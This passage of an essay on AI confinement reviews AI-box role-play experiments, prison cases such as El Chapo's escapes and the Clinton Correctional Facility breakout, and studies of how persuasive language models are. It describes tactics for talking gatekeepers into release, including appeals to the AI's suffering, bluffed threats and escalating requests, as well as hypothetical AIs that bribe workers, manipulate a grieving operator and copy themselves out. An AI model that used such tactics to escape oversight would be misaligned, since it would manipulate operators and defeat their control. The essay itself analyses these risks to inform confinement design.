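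The last of Tuxedage's gatekeepers, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours. The gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, knew that he relied on a script, and set out to disrupt it. The disruption worked until Tuxedage found a way to make the gatekeeper care personally about the conversation. The gatekeeper recognised the tactic just in time, and gave much of the credit to Tuxedage's write-ups.

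Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to another human. The opponent, Ra, was a housemate, and they typed to each other from separate rooms. The game ran well past two hours and left datawitch exhausted. Both have kept the conversation secret, and one of them thinks it would have gone differently if they hadn't expected privacy.

In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the anonymous AI player faced a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. Every suggestion was either illegal to test or had to go to a colleague first, and time ran out after two hours and twenty minutes. The gatekeeper officially won, but by then the AI had obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals, constant video from people's phones, and permission to release tiny robots of its own design into the atmosphere. The player admits that in real life this would amount to letting the AI out.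 Counting only wins and losses therefore misses some of the ways a gatekeeper can fail.

There may also have been an earlier and more successful series. A commenter on Tuxedage's post, citing an "extremely fallible memory", recalled someone who had played many gatekeepers from outside the LessWrong community. All of them released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who considered artificial intelligence immoral and wouldn't discuss it past a certain point. Another commenter thought this was a 2002 report on Yudkowsky's mailing list, probably by Justin Corwin. A user called Arenamontanus cited the same report in *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread, as a success by another player. If the recollection is right, the series is some of the best evidence that ordinary people give in. But the evidence is weak, because the result is half-remembered and there is no reliable count. Tuxedage,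 who had studied the game closely, also believed in 2013 that only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI.

### How the AI players did it

Pinkgothic's game is the only one ending in the AI's release that has a public account in any detail. The two players were friends who often role-played together online. The gatekeeper put pinkgothic's chance of winning at zero, and for most of the game he seemed to be right. He kept asking questions, treated the AI as an early prototype, and gave it little opportunity to make a case.

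Pinkgothic had planned several arguments that all led back to the claim that keeping a thinking being in a box is cruel. This claim emerged in stages during the last half hour. The AI said that isolation was wearing it down and would eventually make it useless. It then realised, or acted as if it had just realised, that its operators could solve this by restoring it from a backup. They might already have done so, perhaps many times, and it would have no way of knowing. It begged the gatekeeper to say that this was the first time, and he released it shortly afterwards.

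The gatekeeper let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes. The players had agreed that the AI would lose after two and a half hours, so he could have won by noticing the time. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a game continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, and a third person who reviewed this one counted it as a win for the AI. She thought the backstory, which said that competent people had built the AI and trusted the gatekeeper's judgement, might have influenced him, though probably not enough to decide the game. Part of the log was reconstructed from memory because his computer restarted in the middle of the game.

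An appeal of this kind doesn't require superhuman insight. Pinkgothic claims no talent for argument and expected to lose. But the gatekeeper must accept, at least during the conversation, that the AI can suffer. Pinkgothic doubts that the appeal would work on people who judge actions purely by their consequences.

Tuxedage has kept his arguments secret but described his approach. He wrote a script in advance and tried to keep the gatekeeper from setting the pace. He explained in the comments that, in the game he won, he relied on rapid arguments and contradictions that left SoundLogic no time to consider each one. He doubts that any single trigger works on everyone, and thinks an AI player has to find out what works on a particular person. He suspects that good novelists would do well at the game, because they can make readers feel for someone who doesn't exist.

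Threats have worked less well. Double warned the gatekeeper that a program was about to send two and a half hours of the most disgusting text on the internet, and would stop only if Double was let out. The program did not exist. The gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged", and Double eventually gave up.

*AI-box experiment* lists other possible arguments, such as that the AI could save people who are dying, or that somebody else will soon build a worse AI. In one, the AI player drops the role-play and argues that a release would make readers take the dangers of AI more seriously, so the gatekeeper should give in for the good of the world.

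### What follows from a release

If Yudkowsky had won his games with that last argument, we would learn almost nothing about confinement from them, because the gatekeepers would have been making a sensible decision about publicity. Yudkowsky says he did not violate the spirit of the experiment, and his ban on real-world considerations arguably rules the argument out. But outsiders can't check, since only the players saw the conversations.

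Yudkowsky (2002) defended the secrecy on the mailing list by predicting that readers of a transcript would say "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that". When pinkgothic published a log, the top commenter began by saying they would never do what this gatekeeper did, but added that the log showed very convincingly that *someone* would release a boxed AI. Publishing therefore seems to have worked better than Yudkowsky feared. People may not admit that an argument would persuade them, but they can see that it would persuade someone else, and a laboratory employs many people who might be persuaded.

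As a compromise, a third person can read the log and report only whether the players kept to the rules. Tuxedage arranged this for his win against SoundLogic and his defeat by the anonymous gatekeeper. This check rules out a bribe in the chat, but not the possibility that the gatekeeper privately wanted something memorable to happen. Hal Finney, one of Yudkowsky's readers, suggested questioning gatekeepers in public before the game so that everyone could see how committed they were.

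Another complaint is that nothing was at stake. A gatekeeper who types "you are out" knows that no AI is about to escape, and $20 was, by datawitch's own account, an irrelevant amount of money. Yudkowsky's third game partly answers this, because that gatekeeper apparently gave up thousands of dollars, but losing money you can afford to lose is still very different from endangering the world. The pretense also puts the AI player at a disadvantage. The player can't offer a real cure, whereas a real AI could offer a treatment that works, and the gatekeeper in pinkgothic's game knew that nobody was really suffering in the box.

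The role-playing is harder to dismiss. Someone who agrees to play usually wants an enjoyable game, and repeating "no" for two hours isn't enjoyable. Pinkgothic noticed that the gatekeeper was so invested in his role that he found it difficult to step out of it, which would have been his best defence. The rules also keep the gatekeeper in the conversation. One commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* said they would often respond to a real AI by thinking about it overnight and asking some other smart people, which the experiment doesn't allow.

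Datawitch replies that the AI players won despite severe handicaps of their own. They had only hours, while a real AI might have months of working days. They could win only if the gatekeeper openly agreed to let them out. And they were human, with no special advantage over the gatekeeper in speed or knowledge. If a human can sometimes do this in an evening, it would be strange if a much more capable AI couldn't.

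This seems right, though limited, and it is enough for what Yudkowsky set out to show. Because his opponents could not imagine what would persuade them, they claimed to know that nothing could. Russell and McFadzean could not imagine it either, but they released him. Years later, datawitch's gatekeeper character also released an AI, despite plenty of warning. If even one of these releases was genuine, failing to think of a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. Alexei drew the same lesson from a game he won.

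Yudkowsky also made a bolder claim, that a superhuman AI can take over a human mind through a text terminal. The games support this much less. They show that some people gave in to some appeals, but Wallace, who took the question seriously, never came close to giving in. A superhuman AI might have succeeded with him, but no number of games between humans could confirm that.

### From volunteers to trained staff

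The release rate of six in 14 games, or 43 percent, is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a gatekeeper gives in, because there were few games and the gatekeepers were not a random sample. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample of some population, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Yudkowsky chose people who thought they couldn't lose, Tuxedage took the highest bidders, and pinkgothic and Ra played people they knew well.

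The games that people write up are also a selected sample. A commenter on datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper, "predictably", and wondered how many other winning gatekeepers never report it. Double's gatekeeper guessed that the disgust bluff would work on 15 percent of LessWrong users. At that rate, an AI player who tried it on seven people would have a 68 percent chance of at least one release, and people would hear about that game. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

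Trained staff should be harder to persuade than these volunteers because they could end the conversation, would have jobs to lose, and could work under a rule that no single person can approve a release. Yudkowsky proposed variants with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them, and none of the games described here used a committee.

Other differences favour the AI. A volunteer knows that every sentence in the next two hours is an attempt to get out, but an administrator reading an error report doesn't. Staff are also exposed far more often. Suppose 20 operators each have one conversation with an AI on 250 working days a year, and each conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a release. Over the year's 5,000 conversations, the chance of at least one release is about 39 percent. This assumes the conversations are independent. In practice they wouldn't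 be, because the first operator to report an attempt would put the others on guard. But the calculation does show that a gatekeeper's win in a single game, even an easy one, isn't enough to establish that a laboratory is safe.

The experiments are more useful as a warning against overconfidence. Several of the gatekeepers who lost, or nearly lost, had considered themselves immune to persuasion. A commenter on datawitch's post pointed out that leading AI companies already have people who read a model's output and decide whether to let it reach the outside world, and suspected that many of them think the same.

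### Games with a language model as the AI

One practical obstacle to better experiments is that hardly anyone wants to play the AI. Double had plenty of applications from would-be gatekeepers. But among those who played the AI, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both came to dislike what the role brought out in them, and pinkgothic was physically shaking by the end. A language model could take the role instead, playing against hundreds of gatekeepers under identical conditions.

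As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fair test of this kind. Such a test would recruit gatekeepers who resemble real operators and offer them a substantial reward for holding out. It would fix the number of games in advance and report all of them, with independent readers checking the logs. Some gatekeepers should face a human playing the AI, for comparison. Some should be free to think overnight or ask a colleague, since nobody knows how much the AI players' success depended on forbidding that. Asking a chatbot to act out an escape would not qualify, because no one has to decide whether to let it out. Controlled persuasion studies are a better guide to what present models can do, although they measure changes in belief and behaviour rather than the decision to open a box.

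## What do prisoners who run criminal organisations from their cells show?

The gatekeepers in the AI-box experiments were volunteers, and nothing dangerous got out when they lost. Prison staff face similar pressure with much more at stake. They know that some prisoners want to escape or keep running a criminal business from inside, and some staff help them even though they could lose their jobs and go to prison themselves.

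Writers on AI safety bring up such cases when someone doubts that software confined to a computer could do much harm. *Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"*, an online FAQ, mentions in one sentence people who escape from jail or control drug empires from inside it. In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, the blogger Chris Said (2023) builds a whole argument on the comparison.

### The "El Chapo model"

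Said begins with three prisoners. He writes that the Mafia boss Lucky Luciano controlled New York Harbor from his cell and that Vincent Basciano ordered killings from prison. The third, Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, led Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel through surrogates while in prison. He bribed almost everyone there so that he could eventually escape, and ordered the murder of a guard who tried to stop him. Said calls Guzmán an "existence proof", a mathematical term for an argument that something exists.

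He then adapts a scenario from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI. Companies notice that their shares do better the more decisions they hand to AI, so some let it manage their money and even their physical security. An AI built to raise the share price decides that it could do so better with a copy of itself elsewhere, or with secret links to AIs at other companies. It bribes or threatens a worker into helping, then uses its first few loyal workers to put pressure on others. Said doesn't know how likely this is, and claims only that Guzmán's example is a good way to convince people that it is possible.

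The AI in this scenario already controls money and guards, so it is hardly confined. It is more like a cartel boss than an AI on a server with no network connection.

The second half of the essay compares the security around Guzmán with the security around chatbots. In Guzmán's prison, according to Said, only a few people could talk to him, prisoners could not read the internet, and there was only one of him. Anyone online can talk to a chatbot, the chatbot has read almost the entire internet, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it. Said concludes that a powerful AI agent would need, at the very least, extremely limited access and unpublished weights. He asks his critics for reasons to be confident that weaker security will be enough, not just reasons why it might be.

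This describes chatbots accurately, but developers sell chatbots to the public and don't claim to be confining them. The prison also confined Guzmán less strictly than its rules required, because he paid staff to ignore them. A better test of the analogy is to compare prisoners with an AI that somebody is seriously trying to confine.

### An adult locked up by five-year-olds

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a jail whose guards are far less capable than the prisoner. A disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you. A group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, because you might overpower them, so you have to teach them to read and then write them instructions. They won't bring you power tools, because they can't tell which ones you could use to break out.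 Tegmark bets that you would try to escape even though you share the children's goal, because their caution mostly slows progress toward it.

He suggests that you could force your way out, especially if the children built the cell, or persuade a guard that releasing you would be better for everyone. You could also ask for a fishing rod, supposedly to teach the children to fish, and use it to lift the keys from a sleeping guard.

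Tegmark's longer story about an AI called Prometheus works like the fishing rod. Prometheus can tell its operators apart by how they type, and works out that one on the night shift is Steve, whose wife has recently died. It puts a convincing likeness of her on the screen. She asks him to type "yes" if it is really him, then to turn on the camera, and the next night to connect her old laptop so that she can recover her memories. None of this seems very dangerous to Steve, but the laptop has had no security updates since she died. Steve's part is a release, and the rest is ordinary hacking. Prometheus hacks the laptop within seconds, and when Steve opens it at home, hidden software spreads from it to other computers, which then attack the box from outside.

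Tegmark's thought experiment helps explain why guards might fail to see what a request is for. It can't show that an AI would be as far ahead of its operators as an adult is ahead of a small child, because Tegmark assumes that at the start. Real prisoners are useful evidence because they are no more intelligent than their guards on average, so whatever they achieve doesn't depend on superior intelligence.

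### Running an organisation from inside

The First Command of the Capital (PCC, from its Portuguese name) is a Brazilian gang that a handful of prisoners founded in a São Paulo prison in 1993. By 2018 it had about 29,000 members. Lessing and Denyer Willis (2019), in *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, report that it controls more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state and is present in every Brazilian state. Its top leaders, most of whom live together in a single prison, have the final say over the organisation both inside and outside prison.

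In 2006 the PCC launched simultaneous attacks on São Paulo's police, banks and public transport, along with riots in more than 90 prisons. The city stood still for four days. The attacks ended only after officials met Marcola, the gang's imprisoned leader.

Lessing and Denyer Willis also had a rarer source, the gang's own paperwork. Police seized it in 2012 when they arrested a PCC bookkeeper and the member in charge of discipline, and a state official later gave Denyer Willis a copy. Over five months, one regional branch supplied 550 kilograms of crack and 90 kilograms of powder cocaine on credit to about 500 dealers in 89 towns. The credit totalled about $3.2 million, or some $6,400 per dealer. Most dealers paid. The gang usually suspended or expelled those who didn't, and rarely used violence. Suspension mattered because the PCC kept careful records and had a reputation for fairness, so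 other criminals took it as a reliable sign of misbehaviour.

The documents cover less than a year and one administrative unit, and contain little about how the gang operates inside prison. They establish that leaders in prison had authority over a business outside, but not how the leaders' instructions got past the staff, which is a significant gap for anyone interested in confinement.

The staff may not have been much of an obstacle. In the interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, David Skarbek, an economist who studies how prisoners govern themselves, says that Latin American prisons mostly just guard the perimeter, often with no officers working inside. If he is right, the PCC is weak evidence about what an organisation could do under attentive supervision.

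The Mexican Mafia, a California prison gang, is a harder test. It has only about 140 members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Code words, smuggled phones, $50 tips* (2024), yet it controls Latino gang members on the streets as well as in jails and prisons. Skarbek argued in a 2011 article that drug dealers who are still free pay the gang a share of their earnings because they expect to end up in the Los Angeles county jails sooner or later. The gang has great power over prisoners there and could punish dealers who had refused to pay.

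Michael Lerma, a member of the gang, extorted drug money from gangs around Pomona between 2012 and 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Pomona Gang Members and Mexican Mafia Associates Sentenced to Life* (2026). He had been in federal custody for about two years when he directed three men to kill another prisoner in a federal jail in Los Angeles over unpaid drug debts. A woman outside the prison used her standing as his "señora", a high-ranking female associate, to solicit a different murder.

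Smuggled phones have made this kind of control much easier. The gang's members once relied on people outside to wire money and look after post office boxes. In *How cellphones in prison have changed the Mexican Mafia* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), one associate says that they now use payment apps, and that he used to stay up until one or two in the morning doing business on his phone. Prison directors and wardens have told Skarbek that phones are an "unstoppable force".

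### Frauds against strangers

Phone fraud is closer than gang leadership to what a confined AI might do, because the victims are strangers who owe the caller nothing. They usually don't know they are talking to a prisoner.

Prisoners in South Carolina used dating websites to target young men in the armed forces, then extorted money from them. One of the prisoners, Dexter Lawrence, was serving 22 years for armed robbery and carjacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South Carolina Inmate Sentenced to Federal Prison*. The whole scheme had more than 300 military victims and took more than $350,000, the department reported when a court sentenced another participant. Several victims killed themselves.

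Prisoners in Georgia telephoned people across the country and told them there were warrants out for their arrest, using internet calling to display the number of the victim's local police department (U.S. Department of Justice, *Georgia inmates found guilty in nationwide jury duty call scheme*). In a similar Georgia fraud, the prisoner Reginald Perkins worked with about 100 people outside and laundered roughly $1 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Inmate sentenced for operating fake jury duty and money laundering scheme*). In Alabama, a prisoner impersonated a Home Depot executive and persuaded the company's employees to issue him cards (Prison Legal News, *Alabama Guard, Prisoners Among 13 Sentenced in Phone Scam*). A confined AI would have to manipulate its operators as the Alabama prisoner manipulated those employees.

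All these prisoners had contraband phones, so their confinement had already partly failed. Their frauds are therefore better evidence of what happens after a small breach than of how the first breach happens. A phone is a small thing for a guard to bring in, but it let the prisoners reach hundreds of strangers. An AI that talks an administrator into an hour of network access might gain similar reach.

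### Getting out with the staff's help

Guzmán escaped from Puente Grande, a Mexican maximum-security prison, in January 2001. In early accounts, he left in a laundry cart. More recent ones suggest that he walked out in a guard's uniform alongside corrupt officers, according to the television network A&E, which also reports that investigators implicated dozens of guards and officials. Said describes him directing the cartel from inside, which is less impressive than the escape because his brother Arturo was free and could run the business for him.

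His second escape, in 2015, relied more on engineering. Accomplices dug a tunnel that came up beneath his shower. According to Small Wars Journal, the guards assigned to watch him were playing solitaire on their computers, with the security camera screens switched off. Their inattention helped him without anyone having to charm them.

The 2015 escape from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State, is a more informative case because the state's Inspector General investigated it in detail and published a 150-page report. Two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, worked in the prison's tailor shop under a civilian supervisor, Joyce Mitchell, who became infatuated with them. Global News' *How two convicted killers escaped from a New York prison* (2016) reports that Sweat told investigators he and Matt "played off that" and promised her a life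 together in Mexico.

Mitchell supplied hacksaw blades, and a guard, Gene Palmer, brought the two men tools from her, hidden in frozen meat. ABC7 New York's *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico* reports that she also smuggled in a road atlas and telephoned to ask about cabins to rent. The men cut through the back walls of their cells, and Sweat spent 85 nights working in the tunnels below to find a way out. They got past the outer wall through a steam pipe and emerged from a manhole.

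Mitchell was supposed to meet them with a car, a gun and camping gear, but she backed out. Police shot Matt dead within three weeks and wounded and captured Sweat two days later. She had been loyal enough to supply the prisoners with tools, but her commitment didn't last until the escape. A confined AI would have the same trouble with any plan that needs a helper to stay committed for months, and less trouble with a plan that needs the helper to act only once.

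Matt and Sweat used both people and flaws in the building. Mitchell gave them blades but did not let them out herself, and they found more tools in the tunnels, which officers were supposed to inspect regularly but didn't. The men would probably still have been in their cells that June if the blades had not arrived or if staff had done the routine checks.

WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) describes how badly those checks failed. A search of Matt's very small cell in March 2015 missed a hole about 18 inches by 14 in the back wall. Officers at the front gate didn't search employees' bags. The Inspector General found that guards would have caught Sweat out of his cell if they had properly done any one of more than 400 required checks.

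Bad luck can't explain four hundred missed checks in a row. If each check had independently had just a 1 percent chance of catching him, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 98 percent. The checks all failed for the same reason. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that guards routinely skipped their rounds, and that the two men chose a night when an officer who didn't make late checks was on duty. Five reviewers at an AI laboratory could likewise all miss the same problem if all five skim.

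The warnings about Mitchell didn't stop her either. Officials had been looking into her relationship with Sweat since February, four months before the escape, but had not interviewed relevant witnesses. Such lapses continued after the scandal. BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster, reported that inspectors making surprise visits to four state prisons that year found officers asleep and basement doors unlocked. The visits followed another improper relationship between a civilian worker and a prisoner at Clinton.

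### How prisoners get people to help

Bribing a guard can be cheap. The guard in the Alabama smuggling case had to forfeit $1,850 in bribes. It probably helps that the guard can tell himself he is only bringing in a phone, not taking part in whatever the prisoner does with it. According to the ABA Journal's *Feds indict 51 people in scams run from Georgia prison*, 15 of the 51 people indicted over scams run with smuggled phones at Autry State Prison were current or former officers.

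Threats work when the prisoner has friends outside. Mitchell said she pretended to agree to a plan to murder her husband, who also worked at Clinton, because she feared Matt would have him killed anyway. Sweat told investigators that Mitchell was the one who wanted her husband dead. Both had reasons to lie, and it is hard to tell, perhaps even for Mitchell, how much of her help came from affection and how much from fear.

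Corrupt relationships between prisoners and officers often begin with favours that look trivial, such as posting a letter or bringing in some food. An officer who agrees has broken a rule and, like the technician who accepted private help from the imaginary laboratory's AI, has something to hide when the next request comes. Trainers commonly warn prison officers in the United States about this pattern. The requests in Tegmark's story escalate in much the same way, from a typed "yes" to a laptop.

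Some intermediaries can get in without breaking a rule. Prisoners have a right to see their lawyers, and officials usually can't listen in. The PCC has an administrative unit devoted to lawyers, whom its members call "neckties". Most lawyers who visit prisoners are only doing their jobs, so a dishonest one is hard to spot.

A lawyer can get a prisoner's messages out despite very strict limits on contact. The US government had cut off nearly all outside contact for Omar Abdel-Rahman, a cleric serving a life sentence for a terrorist conspiracy. His lawyer, Lynne Stewart, had promised in writing to respect those limits, but in 2000 she told a reporter that he no longer supported a ceasefire his followers in Egypt were observing. A federal jury in New York convicted her in 2005 for passing on his messages. She appears to have acted out of sympathy for him, without being bribed or threatened.

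### Do strict limits on communication work?

High-security prisons seem to prevent many escapes, though not all. State officials claimed that nobody had escaped from the Clinton prison before 2015. Guzmán got out of two Mexican prisons, but he was still in a federal "supermax" in Colorado when Said wrote about him. Prisoners there spend most of the day alone in their cells and have little contact with staff, so they have few chances to build the kind of relationship that Matt and Sweat had with Mitchell.

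Preventing an escape is easier than stopping a message. *A Hole at the Center of the State* (Lessing, 2011) describes gang leaders who kept organising the drug trade from maximum-security lockdown. A leader with an organisation waiting outside needs to get very little information out, as does Lampson's dishonest program, which has an accomplice.

Officials can also make matters worse. São Paulo moved PCC leaders to other prisons to break up the gang, but the transfers helped it spread, first through the state and then across Brazil. A laboratory might send a confined AI to several outside teams for testing, to catch problems sooner. This may be worth the risk, but it would similarly increase the number of people in contact with the AI.

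Smuggled phones are a technical problem as well as a human one, because a phone that staff bring in is only useful if it gets a signal. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Let States Jam Prison Cellphones*, Sherri Lydon, then the US attorney in South Carolina, called for letting states block those signals. An AI developer is in a stronger position because it can put a server in a room that blocks radio signals, or leave out the network hardware, without a change in the law.

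Supermax prisons can isolate people because nobody needs anything from the prisoners. A state loses nothing it needs by keeping Guzmán silent for 20 years, but an AI's developers need its answers, so they can't isolate it as completely. The prison setting most like a working AI laboratory is probably the Clinton tailor shop, where prisoners made useful things every day under a supervisor who got to know them.

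### Where a confined AI is worse off than a prisoner

The largest difference is that an AI starts without an organisation. The PCC had years to build one, and prison itself helped. The Small Arms Survey (2010), a research project in Geneva, observes that jailed gang leaders often keep control "in part thanks to" being in prison, where they have power over the inmates their followers will have to live with once they are jailed themselves. Running on a server gives an AI no such power over people outside. It might have some hold over a person who expects it to get out eventually and wants to be on good terms with it when it does, but this would be much weaker than the hold a jailed leader has over a dealer who fears the county jail.

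Gangs can also offer membership as a reward. A leader of the Aryan Brotherhood, another California prison gang, promised two prisoners membership if they carried out a murder, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Aryan Brotherhood Prison Gang Members Sentenced to Two Consecutive Life Terms*. A confined AI has no membership to offer and usually no money, but it could offer useful work, or information such as a stock tip.

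Prisoners can see lawyers and can usually write letters and receive visits, and a court may intervene if officials restrict these rights too much. No law obliges a developer to let an AI talk to anyone, but developers have a commercial reason to do so, and in practice this may give the AI at least as much contact with people as prisoners have.

A developer can also do things to an AI that no prison can do to a person. It can pause the AI for a month while people think. It can restore the AI to its state before a suspicious conversation, erasing whatever it learned there about an operator. It can make a thousand copies, test each on a different simulated administrator, and count how many ask for network access. If New York's officials could have tested copies of Sweat this way, they could have found out how he planned to use Mitchell's infatuation before he had any blades.

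These are large advantages, and I would not want to dismiss them.

They only help, though, if somebody thinks to use them. The officials at Clinton had grounds for suspicion in February, and cell searches missed a hole that was in the wall in March. Logs are likewise no help if nobody reads them. Copies are also an imperfect guide if the AI can tell that the administrator is imaginary and behaves differently with a real one.

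### Where a confined AI is better off

Many copies of an AI can talk to many people at once, if the operators allow it, whereas a prisoner on a smuggled phone can hold only one conversation at a time, mostly at night. This advantage matters most for approaches that rarely work. The South Carolina prisoners could keep trying even if most of the men they contacted ignored them, because each attempt took little time, and an AI's attempts would take even less. The advantage mostly disappears if the AI is strictly confined and can talk to only five operators.

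An AI may also know far more than a prisoner about software, chemistry and people in general, but it might not know more about the particular person it is dealing with. Matt and Sweat saw Mitchell at work and could watch her reactions, while an AI at a text terminal sees only what its operators type. Tegmark avoids this limit by giving Prometheus a huge store of data from the internet and then a camera.

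Escape itself is simpler for software. Sweat had to get his body through a wall, and he and Matt left dummies in their beds so that the guards wouldn't notice they were gone. An AI that copies its weights to another machine leaves the original where it was, so the equivalent of a head count would find nothing missing.

An AI's operators may also be easier to win over than prison staff. Prison staff know that the people they guard have committed crimes and that helping them is itself a crime. Mitchell was sentenced to a maximum of seven years, and Palmer to six months. An AI's operators work with it because it is useful, may have had only good experiences with it, and might break no law by giving it a little more access than their instructions allow. But a laboratory can choose a few well-paid operators, whereas a state prison system has to employ thousands of people.

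### Possible, but how common?

The cases of Guzmán, Mitchell and the PCC show that prisoners can act through other people despite walls and rules. They are better evidence than the AI-box experiments in one important respect, because the people who gave in had a great deal to lose. The prisoners also had no superhuman abilities, which strengthens datawitch's argument that a much more capable AI could get people to act for it too.

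These cases don't show how often prisoners manage this. The Mexican Mafia has about 140 members, and California's state prisons hold roughly 90,000 people. Even if every member were in a state prison, they would make up only about one prisoner in 600, and the rest don't run anything comparable. In most recorded escapes in the United States, somebody walks away from a minimum-security camp or fails to come back from leave. Unlike the Clinton escapees, these prisoners don't have to bribe anyone or cut through a wall. The closest AI equivalent is a model that its developers barely confined.

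Developers would put an AI in a strict box because they thought it unusually capable, which is some reason to compare it with Guzmán rather than with an ordinary prisoner such as a car thief. But Guzmán's success owed a lot to money and armed followers, which a capable AI might not have, and choosing him as the model because he succeeded assumes that the AI would succeed too.

Skarbek found that dominant gangs form in large prison systems where officials provide too little order, but not in small systems such as South Carolina's or in women's prisons. He predicts that the gangs would become much weaker if California built another 100 prisons so that it could manage each one more closely. If confinement depends this much on how well staff run a prison, no single rate from prisons can be applied to AI laboratories, which will differ from one another at least as much as prisons do.

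Court cases are a poor measure of how easily prison staff can be corrupted. Fifteen officers were indicted over the Autry scams, but the indictments don't record how many of their colleagues refused a bribe or were never offered one. The news covers spectacular escapes but not refusals, which makes staff look easier to corrupt than they are. But court records probably also miss guards who bring in one phone for money and never do it again.

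## How well do present AI systems change what people believe and do?

Unlike court cases, experiments on persuasion also count the people who are not persuaded. Researchers assign participants at random to talk with an AI model or to do something else, and compare the groups afterwards. Most participants are paid survey-takers who chat by text about politics or quiz questions, and none is guarding a confined AI.

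Older research found no clear advantage for AI over people. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with about 54,000 people and found AI and human communicators equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* The results changed with the language models of the next few years.

### Political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive by having 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. Participants who talked to the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved 11.8 points further than a control group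 that had no persuasive conversation. An older version of GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

An average shift of 12 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Researchers usually report the average, but it isn't the most relevant number here, because a confined AI that wants a gatekeeper to let it out needs to move one person a lot.

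Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US election, in which a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine. On a less familiar question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits.

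In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote that day. Even the American shifts are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

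Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Such a warning therefore doesn't make people immune to persuasion, though it may have made these participants harder to persuade.

### Contests with paid and expert persuaders

Opinion questions about tax or immigration have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model has informed people or misled them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

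People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. When a persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62 percent if the persuader was human and 55 percent if it was Claude, a drop about twice as large. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was about as persuasive as the humans overall, but better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

Most people are not especially persuasive, even when paid, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Finally, they hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who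 had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary survey-takers did, 5.6 points further than the tournament's best performers, 5.9 further than the canvassers and 4.6 further than the debaters. Many of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. None of the 275 people in the contests with laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

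The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Limiting how much an AI can write makes it less persuasive, even if it still has room for an argument. This is probably the most useful result here for anyone designing an AI's confinement. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and a laboratory that asks its AI for long reports removes the limit.

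### What makes a model persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

A larger model is more persuasive, but not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power makes it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

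Training a model to persuade also made it more persuasive. The researchers built a second model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for the models whose weights anyone can download. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A laboratory therefore can't assume that only its largest models are persuasive.

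The researchers also compared simply asking the AI to be persuasive with telling it to use specific techniques, such as storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which worked 27 percent better than the simple request.

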